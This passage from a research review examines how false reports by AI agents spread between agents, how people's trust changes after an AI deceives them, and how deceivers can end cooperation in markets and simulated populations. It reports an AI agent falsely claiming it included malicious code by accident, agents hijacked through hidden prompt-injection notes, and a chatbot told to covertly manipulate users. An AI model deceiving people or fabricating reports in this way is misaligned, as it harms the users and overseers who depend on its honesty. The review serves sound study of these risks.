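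The researchers then withdrew the fabricator at round 5. By round 10, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points. They ran this test only on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and newer models may behave differently. The fabricator's articles also stayed online, where others could still read them, just as the false testimony in the turnip experiment stayed on record after the speaker was removed. Switching off the hospital's purchasing agent would likewise leave its reports in the shared files unless someone also cleared them.

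Yu and colleagues cite a similar case from outside the laboratory, a 2026 investigation in China in which paid services published many online articles about a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. People, not agents, arranged this deception, but the assistants still treated the planted articles as evidence.

### When groups correct errors

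*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had no intention to deceive. Three agents debated questions about common sense, general knowledge and ethics after some of them had read a misleading passage. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote of three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of misled agents but no debate.

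With one misled agent in three, debate was never significantly better than simply counting votes. On the ethics questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misled agent sometimes persuaded the others. Groups with one misled member can look robust simply because the other two outvote it. With two or three misled agents, counting votes mostly preserves the error, but debate recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy when the agents voted at the end, and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer decided.

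True information even had an advantage over false information on the common-sense questions. Giving one agent a correct passage brought the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while misleading one agent did only 25% to 28% of the damage of misleading all three. The turnip experiment showed the reverse, probably because an agent can check an answer to a common-sense question against its own knowledge, but can learn about the turnip's last move only from a witness. Researchers could test this explanation by letting agents in the turnip experiment look inside the pantry in exchange for a small penalty.

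Discussion helped in the turnip experiment too, as long as every agent was honest. Before the agents shared anything with each other, no group had a majority for the truth, and three rounds of discussion raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. With a deceiver present, the same three rounds mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the false location. Discussion tended to strengthen whichever account had gained support when the agents first read the testimony.

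Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found something similar with six agents that answered factual questions over five rounds. He estimated a reproduction number, the average number of further agents that come to accept each false claim. A value below 1 means the claim dies out. In the worked example, the equivalent figure is β·ρ divided by δ, which is 1.2 for the fully linked group and 0.8 for the ring. In runs without an attacker, Jamshidi's estimate was well below 1. It rose above 1 when he planted false claims through one agent (about 1.05) or corrupted the agent that checked the others (1.21).

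Groups are therefore most likely to correct an error when their members can check it independently and nobody has planted it. Software agents cannot independently check a stock report, because they cannot look at the shelf. Even when agents have relevant knowledge, debate may not correct an error. When all three agents had read a misleading passage, they were still 16 to 45 percentage points less accurate after debating than a single agent that had not read it.

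### Warnings, provenance, isolation and rollback

Remedies either make agents less likely to adopt a false claim, which lowers β, or make them more likely to drop it, which raises δ. The studies mostly measured different outcomes, so the figures in the table can be compared only within the same study.

| Remedy | Study | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence warning that information may be unreliable | Becker and colleagues | Up to 18 points more accuracy when all agents were misled and voted | No significant loss when the information was true |
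| Reminder to think independently | Yu and colleagues | Acceptance fell from 84.4% to 79.7% | Not reported |
| Labels on official pages | Yu and colleagues | Acceptance fell from 84.4% to 83.4% | Not reported |
| Articles refuting the claim | Yu and colleagues | Acceptance fell from 84.4% to 57.1% | Someone must know the claim is false |
| Correction sent to every agent | Yu and colleagues | Acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8% | Someone must also be able to reach every agent |
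| Record of claims, with blocking and rollback | Xie and colleagues | Work free of the falsehood rose from 32% with self-checking to 89–94% | 1.7 to 4.5 times as much text processing |
| Isolation of unreliable agents | Jamshidi | False claims fell from 11.8% to 10.4% | Fewer agents taking part |
| Isolation, outside checks and trust scores together | Jamshidi | False claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2% | About 17% more per question |

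Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and who has passed it on. Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between agents and keeps this record. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that match. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the filter returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite, a step the researchers call rollback. The filter either passes on new claims with a warning label or holds them for an outside check, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be.

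The strictest setting kept 94% of finished work free of the planted falsehood, but used 57,610 tokens (the small units of text that models process) for each usable result. The fastest setting kept 89% free of it with 21,227 tokens, so it gave most of the benefit with far fewer tokens. Self-checking by the agents used 12,749. Time per result was 92 seconds with self-checking, 150 on the fastest setting and 218 on the strictest.

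Enforcement mattered more than detection. When the researchers kept the checks but removed blocking and rollback, only 3% of the work was free of the falsehood, about the same as with no defence. Two rival defences also stopped many falsehoods, but mostly by stopping the work, so they produced a usable and correct result in only 11% and 16% of tasks.

The filter could check new claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the tasks, an advantage the hospital would lack. Provenance would help the hospital by showing that three documents about saline all go back to one report, but it could not show whether the report was true. It would also fail if an agent could alter the provenance record.

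Checking whether sources are independent had mixed results. Yan and colleagues told all their agents to do this in the second round of discussion, but groups with a deceiver still usually failed. They then added three observers who had no evidence of their own. The observers often traced claims back to the original testimony, and majorities for the false location fell by 90%. Majorities for the true location also fell, because the observers mostly made the group less certain. That uncertainty may still be useful when someone can settle the question. If the hospital's agents recorded the saline as "unknown" rather than "checked", a £30 recount could prevent a £1,000 shortage.

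Isolation removes an agent from the exchange when too many of its claims prove false. Jamshidi found that a strict threshold cut the rate of false claims to 6.1% but isolated nearly two of the six agents on average. A looser threshold allowed 7.2% and isolated 1.2 agents, with better accuracy overall, because the group kept more of its useful members. These results come from a single-author preprint whose tables give different rates of false claims under the complete defence, 7.2% in one and 8.1% in another. His finding about the corrupted checker matters for every remedy that relies on a checker, since a false report becomes more persuasive once it passes a trusted check.

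Corrections worked best when they reached every agent. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 28% of agents still accepted the false claim after a message was sent to all of them, compared with 57% when agents had to find correcting articles through search. Both remedies require someone to discover the falsehood first. A general warning can work before then. The one-sentence warning tested by Becker and colleagues is short enough to use everywhere, whereas a separate agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy.

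### From small networks to workplaces

The experiments involved three to ten agents, a few rounds and a falsehood that the researchers supplied, so they test how a false report spreads, not how often agents would produce one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from Australia's Gradient Institute, advises organisations to ask whether a test measures what it claims to measure and matches real outcomes. It also recommends testing in stages, from simulations to limited use, gradually increasing exposure to possible harm.

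The laboratory setup probably exaggerates the spread, because the agents had to read one another's messages and usually had nothing outside the conversation to check. In a hospital, a false record won't match the shelves, the deliveries or what nurses see, which raises δ. Many real agents also see only the few documents they need for a task.

In other ways, the experiments probably understate how readily a false report spreads. Their agents discussed whether a claim was true, while a supplier's agent that reads "stock checked" releases the reserve without questioning it. Records lasted ten rounds in the experiments but last for months in real systems. Real networks can also be much larger, as the one in the Hugging Face incident was. Each experiment had one operator who could install a filter or send a correction to everyone, whereas nobody has such control over both the hospital's agents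 and the supplier's. Reid and colleagues likewise limited their advice to agents within a single organisation.

Most of the experiments gave every agent the same model, as many workplaces do. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. If the agents also share faults, a second agent adds less protection than a second opinion normally would.

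A hospital could measure its own rates instead of relying on laboratory figures. It could plant 100 harmless false entries, such as wrong counts of paper clips, and follow them for a week. If staff and agents corrected ten on the first day, the correction rate, δ, would be about 0.1 a day. If 30 new documents repeated the planted entries that same day, the false information would be spreading three times as fast as the hospital was removing it.

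## How people's trust changes after an AI deceives them

People usually accept what they read, much as the agents in these experiments did. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with truth-default theory. According to the summary in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), people treat information as true until something in the context seems suspicious. A ward manager who reads "stock checked" moves on to the next job without asking herself whether the agent is lying.

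Step 3 of the claim therefore depends first on whether people find out about the deception. If they then lost trust only in the agent that deceived them, the hospital could replace it and carry on. The later steps follow only if distrust spreads to other AI systems, the companies that make them or the institutions that use them.

### Losing trust and regaining it

In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose there are two kinds of purchasing agent, honest ones whose reports are true 99% of the time and deceptive ones whose reports are true 90% of the time. A nurse is 90% sure that hers is honest. One true report raises her confidence only to 90.8%, because both kinds usually report the truth. But a false report is ten times as likely to come from a deceptive agent, so one false report cuts her confidence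 to 47%. She would then need 25 true reports in a row to be 90% sure again.

Experiments with robots have found a similar pattern. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate and repeatedly rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help and stayed away for 30 seconds. Among the half of players who saw only the message "I'm busy", average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26. The robot then helped as before, but after four more ratings trust had risen only to 6.21, regaining about half of what it had lost. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which trust grew gradually while a robot worked well and fell by a larger amount after each mistake.

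Other evidence suggests the loss can be temporary or small. The remaining players in the firefighting game saw a message explaining that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Their trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74, then recovered to 7.89. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users who had received false or misleading answers. Afterwards, 54.1% kept using it, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. In interviews with 12 of them, some said they trusted ChatGPT more once they saw its advantages.

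The robot refused openly, and the ChatGPT users complained most often of oversimplified or outdated answers, so neither study is about lies in the ordinary sense. The survey also recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, so it missed anyone who had given up on it earlier. Together, the two studies suggest that a single striking event can sharply reduce trust, but a useful system can keep most of its users.

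People can also lose too much trust in an AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people in a prediction task trusted an AI less after following its advice made their answer worse. Their later predictions suffered because the AI was still better than they were on average.

### Most people miss the deception

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI agent misleads them. The researchers had 303 people each complete three of nine office and everyday tasks with AI agents, and simulated attacks in which an outsider secretly takes control of the agent. In a task about choosing the best job candidate, a hidden note in a CV made the agent change its ranking. In another, the agent inflated the price of one travel option to favour a rival seller. The researchers then asked participants whether anything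 in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Of the participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed, and 2.7% correctly described what had happened. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25.0%. The paper gives two different sets of sizes for the three groups, so the differences between warnings are less certain than the finding that few participants noticed overall.

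The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, about twice as many as the three groups' rates would imply if they were shares of participants. A per-task rate would mean that someone who uses a deceptive agent every day has many chances to notice.

A deception may also be discovered because many people see it. If each reader has an independent 2.7% chance of recognising a report as false, the chance that at least one reader does is 24% with ten readers and about 94% with 100. These figures are probably too high, because a report that convinces one person tends to convince others for the same reasons. Even so, a widely used product is probably more likely to be caught deceiving people than an agent whose reports only a few hospital staff read.

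Knowing a task was important didn't help participants much in noticing attacks. They rated a medical task the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Technical specialists did no better than other people (6.8% compared with 9.6% when given the general warning).

People who missed an attack often reported more trust in agents afterwards, especially if they had seen the stronger warnings. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. In the hospital, staff who have worked with the purchasing agent for months without noticing its false reports may trust it more than they did at the start.

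In these tests, the deception came from an outsider, not from the agent's own training. This makes little difference to detection, since the user sees the same false output either way. It could affect how people react once they find out, because they may be angry at the attacker.

### Repeated exposure to misleading explanations

People might grow suspicious over time even if they miss individual deceptions. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 205 people and 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations to defend them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

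Trust fell by an average of 0.005 points per task, or 0.2 points over 40 tasks, on a scale whose ends are six points apart. This decline was tiny, though a trend this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). The average ratings fell a little more, from about 4.9 near the start to 4.5 near the end. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so trust that matched their accuracy would have ended far lower.

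Most people's trust in AI overall also stayed stable. At least 62% gave the same rating before and after the study. Another 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and 10.9% moved the other way.

The main reason seems to be that participants judged answers by their explanations. When they said they based their trust on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones (average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, the gap was much wider (4.47 and 5.76). On questions about biology, medicine and health, participants trusted wrong answers more than correct ones (5.10 and 4.76).

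Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong made almost no difference to trust in the next one. A lie can damage trust only if someone detects it, so this result may still be consistent with Slovic's asymmetry. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell to about 2.0 after ten detected attacks in a row, but they counted an attack as detected whenever a person gave a trust rating of 1 to 3. Someone who habitually gives low ratings would therefore appear to detect many attacks in a row and would then give another low rating, even if their trust had never changed.

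### When people learn about the manipulation

To test step 3 more closely, researchers have to tell people about the deception. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions, and to hide this aim.

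After the chatbot's third reply, 238 people saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. The screen then labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic and explained how the tactic might work. The other 250 people talked to the same chatbot without warnings. Afterwards, everyone rated the chatbot. They then learned its hidden aim and answered the same questions about AI assistants in general that they had answered before the conversation.

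| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| This chatbot was sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| This chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |
| AI assistants are honest about their aims | 5.03, then 4.52 | 4.83, then 4.26 |
| AI assistants give useful, competent advice | 5.26, then 5.04 | 5.22, then 4.84 |
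| AI assistants have users' best interests in mind | 4.60, then 4.54 | 4.61, then 4.18 |
| I would act on AI advice without checking it | 3.29, then 2.99 | 3.47, then 3.07 |

People who received warnings trusted the chatbot much less. They also moved less towards the harmful belief it was promoting, by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with 15.3 for people who weren't warned. The gap in trust was wider for the chatbot's sincerity than for its capability, which suggests that people partly separated its honesty from its skill.

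The timing of the discovery also mattered. When the unwarned group learned of the hidden aim, their willingness to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63. In the warned group it fell by less, from 3.23 to 2.81. Both groups now knew that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them, but those who found out late still gave its advice more weight. Similarly, staff at a hospital that discovers months of false stock reports may go on relying on some of them.

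The warnings in this experiment were unusually reliable because they were based on the chatbot's record of the tactics it had planned. When two researchers tried to label the tactics from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. In ordinary use, people would more often learn about a deception from a vague news story or a colleague's suspicion, and they could react differently.

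### From one agent to other AI systems

Trust in AI assistants in general also fell, but by less. Belief in their honesty dropped by about half a point, roughly a third of the gap between the two groups' ratings of the chatbot's sincerity. This comparison is rough because it sets a change over time against a difference between groups. People without warnings showed no significant change in their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind.

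The experiment also cannot show how much of the general fall came from the deception, because everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot and no comparison group talked to an honest one. Reading about manipulation before answering the questions again might alone have lowered some ratings.

Other experiments found that one system's behavior affected how people saw other systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used several algorithms for tasks such as forecasting. After one algorithm performed badly, they were less willing to use other, unrelated ones, which the researchers called a "one bad apple" effect. The algorithm made errors rather than lying, but the result is relevant to step 4 because it concerns willingness to use a system.

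*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied how people react to deliberate misconduct. About 700 people read a story about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant put malicious software on company computers so it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind on its work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. The misconduct made readers think worse of the assistant's morals and of similar assistants in general, about equally for chatbots and humans.

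In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants were asked about all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct still worsened people's moral judgement of AIs, but one human's did not affect their judgement of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more alike than humans. If so, a hospital's staff may struggle to tell a deceptive purchasing agent from an honest one made by someone else.

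These were moral judgements about a story, and a person could think worse of AIs in general without trusting their own assistant any less. The same paper describes 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programmes, in which one AI's mistake also damaged people's view of other AIs more than one person's mistake damaged their view of other people.

People do make some distinctions in whether they trust an AI, at least between kinds of question put to a single system. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports an experiment in which an AI gave confident wrong answers to one kind of question, such as maths, but not to another, such as trivia. Participants' trust then differed between the two kinds. People may likewise be able to learn that one company's agent is less honest than another's, provided they can see which agent did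 what.

The evidence that distrust spreads to other AI systems is fairly consistent, but Smith and colleagues found that views of AI assistants in general changed much less than views of the chatbot. Even a small average fall might lead some people to stop using AI if they were already close to doing so.

### Trust in the maker and the institution

The experiments provide more evidence about how people blame makers and institutions than about how much they trust them. In the ChatGPT survey, about half of the participants held its designers or creators responsible for misleading answers, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible and 10% held users responsible. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed a service robot's mistake more on the firm that had deployed it than on the robot. They also cite an experiment in which 513 people read about harmful decisions and blamed an AI less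 than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision.

This suggests that a hospital could take much of the blame for its agent's false reports. But a patient who blames the hospital for running out of saline may still trust its surgeons. The welfare experiments measured people's views of other AI systems, but not whether people also lost trust in the government.

An experiment could test whether an AI agent's lies damage trust more than its errors do, and how far the extra damage spreads. Researchers could show two groups the same false report of a hospital's stock, then tell one group that a scanner had failed and the other that the agent had made up the report to finish sooner. A third group would see a true report. Everyone would then rate their trust in the agent, its maker, an unrelated agent and the hospital. The difference between the first two groups' ratings would measure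 the extra damage from lying.

### Apologies, explanations and good conduct

When people regain trust quickly, withdrawal has less time to spread. Most research on repairing trust in machines is about robots that make mistakes. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes mixed results for apologies, denials and explanations, and suggests that their success may depend on the timing, severity and type of the failure.

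In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on construction tasks. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust when the task was delivering materials, and 38% when it was counting bricks and reporting the number.

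Some of the research comes closer to addressing dishonesty because it concerns a robot's integrity. Webb and colleagues cite a study in which no repair strategy fully restored trust in a robot's integrity after repeated violations. In another, the most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances, and the least effective one admitted a failure of integrity.

Studies of robot errors and refusals are only indirect evidence about how people respond to lies. People who doubt a robot's ability after an error may still believe its apology, but a lie gives them a reason to doubt the apology too. Apologies and other verbal repairs may therefore work less well for a deceptive agent than they did in those studies.

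Explanations could also restore trust when they shouldn't. In the firefighting game, players could not see the robot helping anyone leave the building, so a false explanation might have restored their trust as well as a true one. A deceptive agent could exploit this by making a false excuse, as the agent in the British test did when it claimed to have included its malicious code by accident.

A run of good conduct is better evidence than an apology, but only if someone verifies it. In the example of the two kinds of purchasing agent, the nurse needed 25 true reports to regain her confidence. If each recount costs £30, checking all 25 would cost £750. Staff can gather this evidence by continuing to use the agent and recounting its orders. If the hospital switches the agent off, staff learn nothing more about it, and their distrust may persist even after the vendor has fixed the problem.

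### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Most of these experiments asked people how much they trusted a system, which does not directly show whether they would withdraw from it. In the study by Smith and colleagues, warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions by 1.5 points but reduced plans to act on its advice by only 1.0. Among people who received warnings, 40.5% of messages to the chatbot showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. These percentages include some messages sent before the first warning. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so anyone who wanted to stop talking to the chatbot sooner had to abandon the study.

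People's accounts of their own caution are also unreliable. In the tests with hijacked agents, 75.9% of participants said beforehand that they often checked AI output, yet most attacks went unnoticed. Among those who received the stronger warnings and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more careful in future, but Li and colleagues did not follow up to check whether they were.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* measured trust through bets, which can reveal more than ratings because a bet is a choice. It reports that five examples in which the AI misstated its confidence were enough to have a lasting effect on trust. But a loss of trust changes behaviour only when it is large enough to make another choice look better. In the hospital example, the threshold for recounting is 97%, so a nurse who lowers her estimate of an honest agent's accuracy from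 99% to 98% still has no reason to recount.

The experimental settings could distort the results in either direction. Many participants were paid volunteers who already used AI often, so people who distrust and avoid AI were probably under-represented. Nobody in the studies lost money or missed an operation because of a false report, and real harm might provoke a stronger reaction. However, people at work may have to keep using an agent that a volunteer would reject.

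The studies were also short. The firefighting game lasted about 20 minutes, the chatbot study 30, the tests with hijacked agents 40 and the study of misleading explanations 45. Sessions of this length can capture a first reaction to a deception, but in a workplace people go on to discuss it with colleagues, read about similar cases and see whether the agent deceives them again. Their distrust could fade within a week or grow.

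## How deceivers can end cooperation in a population

People may leave a system without becoming angry or alarmed, because honest work in it is no longer worthwhile. Step 4 of the claim then happens slowly, as one supplier or contributor after another gives up. Economists described this kind of exit decades before AI agents existed. More recent studies have simulated it in populations with deceivers, and a few experiments have put AI agents in markets where it could occur.

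### When buyers pay for the average

Buyers of AI agents' reports can be like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, who cannot tell good cars from bad. Suppose an honest stock report is worth £100 to a hospital and costs its supplier £60, because someone has to count the stock. A deceptive report costs almost nothing to produce and is worth nothing. Hospitals can't tell the two apart, but they know roughly what share of reports are deceptive, so they pay the average value of a report.

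If 20% of reports are deceptive, the price is £80 and an honest supplier makes a profit of £20 on each report. At 40%, the price is £60 and the supplier makes no profit. Above 40%, honest suppliers lose money on every report, so they leave, and the remaining reports are all worthless. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) states the general condition that only sellers whose costs are below the price are willing to trade.

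Real suppliers have different costs, so some leave earlier than others. Imagine 80 honest suppliers whose costs range evenly from £30 to £90, which keeps the average at £60, and 25 deceptive ones. Each sells one report. The price starts at £76, so honest suppliers with costs above £76 leave. This lowers the average value of the reports, so the price drops and the next most expensive suppliers leave too. The process stops with about 47 honest suppliers and a price of about £65. With 30 deceptive suppliers, it continues until every honest supplier has left, although only 27% of suppliers were deceptive at the start.

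A small increase in deception can therefore turn a partial exit into a complete one. Average quality alone does not show how much deception that takes. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) argues that two markets with the same average quality can deteriorate at different speeds and stop at different levels, depending on how quality varies among the sellers.

Akerlof's argument requires buyers to at least suspect that some reports are false. If the deception stays hidden, hospitals keep paying £100, honest suppliers keep earning £40, and nobody has a reason to leave. The hospitals bear the loss instead. This kind of exit is therefore part of the exposed route.

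*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes an experiment with AI agents in a similar market. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one deceptive party secretly controlled some of the sellers, advertising poor cars as better ones. Buyers made about ten bids a round with three deceptive sellers and about six with nine, so trade shrank but did not stop. Deceptive sellers took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them and 10–17% when there were nine, so the buyers avoided many of the bad cars. There were only three runs of each condition, and the experiment is better evidence about buyers' caution than about whether honest sellers would give up.

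### A game in which agents can pretend to contribute

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) models a population of agents that share a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to provide it. The model has no prices or buyers. The public good is meant to represent shared knowledge. Contributors add true information, and free-riders use it without adding any.

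Five agents play at a time. Each can pay 1 into a common pot, and the game triples the pot and divides it equally among all five. If everybody contributes, each receives 3, a gain of 2. If one agent keeps its money while the other four contribute, the pot is worth 12 and each share is 2.4, so the free-rider gains 2.4 and the contributors only 1.4. Every agent does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but if nobody contributes, nobody gains anything.

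The simulation has 100 agents, each with one of these strategies:

- Cooperators contribute, and also pay a tax of 0.5 that supports the agents who punish or investigate.
- Open free-riders don't contribute, and risk a fine.
- Loners stay out of the game and receive a fixed 0.3.
- Central punishers contribute, and pay 0.7 in advance towards a common system of fines.
- Individual punishers contribute, and pay 0.7 for each open free-rider they fine after a game.
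- Deceivers don't contribute but pretend that they have, so neither kind of punisher fines them.
- Investigators contribute, and pay to question others and to punish the deceivers they find.

Two other strategies combine investigation with one kind of punishment. Each simulation includes only some of the strategies, so the researchers could compare ways of policing the population.

After a game, agents may copy another strategy, usually one that earns more. Under strong imitation they always copy the better strategy, but under weaker imitation they sometimes fail to. They also switch at random at a rate of 0.001, so a strategy that has died out can return. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times, with 100,000 games per run.

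### What happened when deceivers joined

Sarkadi and colleagues call a strategy cooperative if it contributes to the pot, so their totals for cooperation include punishers and investigators.

| Policing in the population | Cooperate | Free-ride, openly or secretly | Stay out | Cooperate under weaker imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, no deceivers | Over 99% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | Over 99% |
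| Both kinds of punisher, deceivers added | 19.5% | 61.8% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| Investigators and central punishers | 18.7% | 59.4% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
| Investigators and individual punishers | 20.3% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% |
| Agents that investigate and punish centrally | 13.4% | 60.2% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Agents that investigate and punish individually | 77.0% | 15.9% | 7.0% | 27.8% |

(Except in the last column, the figures are for strong imitation.)

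Adding deceivers also brought back open free-riding, which rose from almost nothing to 32%. Deceivers themselves made up 29%. A likely explanation is that deceivers, who pay neither contributions nor fines, earned more than the punishers, so agents stopped punishing and open free-riding became profitable again.

Under these payoffs, honest agents also have a reason to leave long before free-riders do, as in Akerlof's market. Ignoring taxes and fines, everyone receives 3x if a fraction x of the participants contributes. A contributor is left with 3x − 1, which is less than the loner's 0.3 once fewer than about 43% contribute. A free-rider keeps the full 3x, which falls below 0.3 only when fewer than 10% contribute.

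How soon contributors leave depends on what they can get elsewhere. Sarkadi and colleagues set the loner's payoff at 0.3 to encourage participation, whereas the earlier models they built on used 1. With a loner's payoff of 1, contributors would do better to leave once fewer than 67% contributed. Similarly, hospital staff who can easily go back to counting by hand would abandon a shared stock system sooner than staff who cannot.

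Agents in the model can leave simply because they notice that others earn more, without discovering a deceiver. Hidden deception can therefore cause withdrawal without the loss of trust in step 3, a path that the five steps leave out. For example, people might stop contributing accurate figures to a shared database because they gain too little from the work, without ever learning that others were inventing theirs.

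The large difference between the first two rows is between separate simulations. Every simulation began with a population of open free-riders, so the results show whether cooperation could grow and last, not how an already cooperative society declines.

### Why only one kind of policing worked

Investigation alone failed partly because it was expensive. An investigator pays 0.5 for each cooperator or deceiver it questions, and another 0.5 to punish each deceiver it catches. The model divides the total by about 25 because an investigator meets only a few agents at a time. With 60 cooperators and 20 deceivers, the cost is about 1.8 per game, well above the contribution of 1, and two-thirds of it is spent on questioning cooperators. The tax covers some of the cost, but investigators never made up more than about 5% of the population when they worked separately from punishers.

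Cheating also shifted from deception to open free-riding. With investigators and central punishers, the share of deceivers fell from 29% to 21%, but the share of open free-riders rose from 32% to 38%. If a hospital network punished false stock reports but ignored missing ones, its members might stop reporting.

In the successful arrangement, the same agents investigated and punished, and they punished individually. An individual punisher pays only when there is someone to fine, so its costs fall as free-riding becomes rare, while a central punisher pays in advance every time. When agents combined investigation with central punishment, cooperation was lower than with no investigation.

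The recovery to 77% consisted almost entirely of agents that both investigated and punished. They made up about 74% of the population, while plain cooperators made up under 3%. Under the model's cost formula, these agents question cooperators and deceivers but not one another, so investigating barely reduces their payoff once almost everyone does it. In a real organisation, people who check reports also need someone to check them. The share of investigating punishers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

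Cooperation in this version of the game also depended on strong imitation. Weaker imitation cut it to 28%, but made almost no difference in the other five versions. People often change their habits slowly, so the lower figure may describe them better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems can adjust much faster. One update to a shared model could change thousands of agents on the same day. But fast imitation also spreads deception when deception is rewarded. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews experiments in which language-model agents became less honest once honesty was no longer the most profitable choice.

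### What the researchers built into the model

In the simulation, deceivers escape ordinary punishment by definition, so the failure of ordinary punishers to control them is no evidence that real deceivers would escape so completely. The simulation is more informative about the side effects, such as the return of open free-riding and the failure of most kinds of investigation.

The model's measure of trust is also unusual. For a population of N agents with n_D open free-riders, trust is

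t = (N − n_D) / N

The model counts deceivers as cooperators because they look like cooperators to everyone else. A population of 100 deceivers would therefore have a trust level of 1, the maximum. Sarkadi and colleagues justify this with truth-default theory, which holds that people keep trusting others when they see no evidence of deception. But trust in the model would stay at 1 even if investigators exposed deceivers every day. The simulation therefore doesn't show how people react to an exposed lie, and its results apply to step 4 only where people leave because they get too little reward.

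This measure of trust affects the cost of deception. One part of that cost is the mental effort of keeping up a pretence, which the researchers calculate as the number of agents to fool × (1 − t) × (1 − skill). Skill runs from 0 to 1 and is normally 0.5. If nobody free-rides openly, t is 1 and this effort is zero, however many deceivers there are. The other part is the risk of leaving evidence for investigators, which also falls as skill rises.

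When a deceiver's skill is close to 1, both costs almost disappear and deception wins, even against agents that investigate and punish individually. This is worrying for AI agents that write fluently, given how well persuasive explanations worked in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. But skill in the model covers everything that helps a deceiver avoid detection, and fluent writing won't hide missing stock from an agent that checks. An agent's effective skill may be close to 1 for claims that nobody can check and much lower for a report of how much stock is left.

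Heavier penalties reduced the number of deceivers wherever investigators could impose them, but they increased overall cooperation only when the same agents investigated and punished. With central punishment, cooperation began to improve only when the penalty exceeded 800, a thousand times its normal value. Raising the tax helped individual policing, but it increased deception in populations with no investigators, because honest cooperators were paying for protection that did not work.

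### How few deceivers it takes

In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) instead started with a population of 50 agents that used mostly cooperative strategies. Pairs of agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that cooperated earned 3 points each, and two that betrayed each other earned 1 each. If only one betrayed, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. In each generation, offspring of more successful agents replaced the two lowest-scoring agents, and random mutation could introduce betrayal or deception.

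Deceivers in this simulation alter a victim's memory of the last three moves it has seen. One kind replaces those moves with random ones, which confuses the victim. The other changes betrayals to cooperation, which gives the victim a false belief. Each deception lowers the deceiver's payoff, whether or not it helps.

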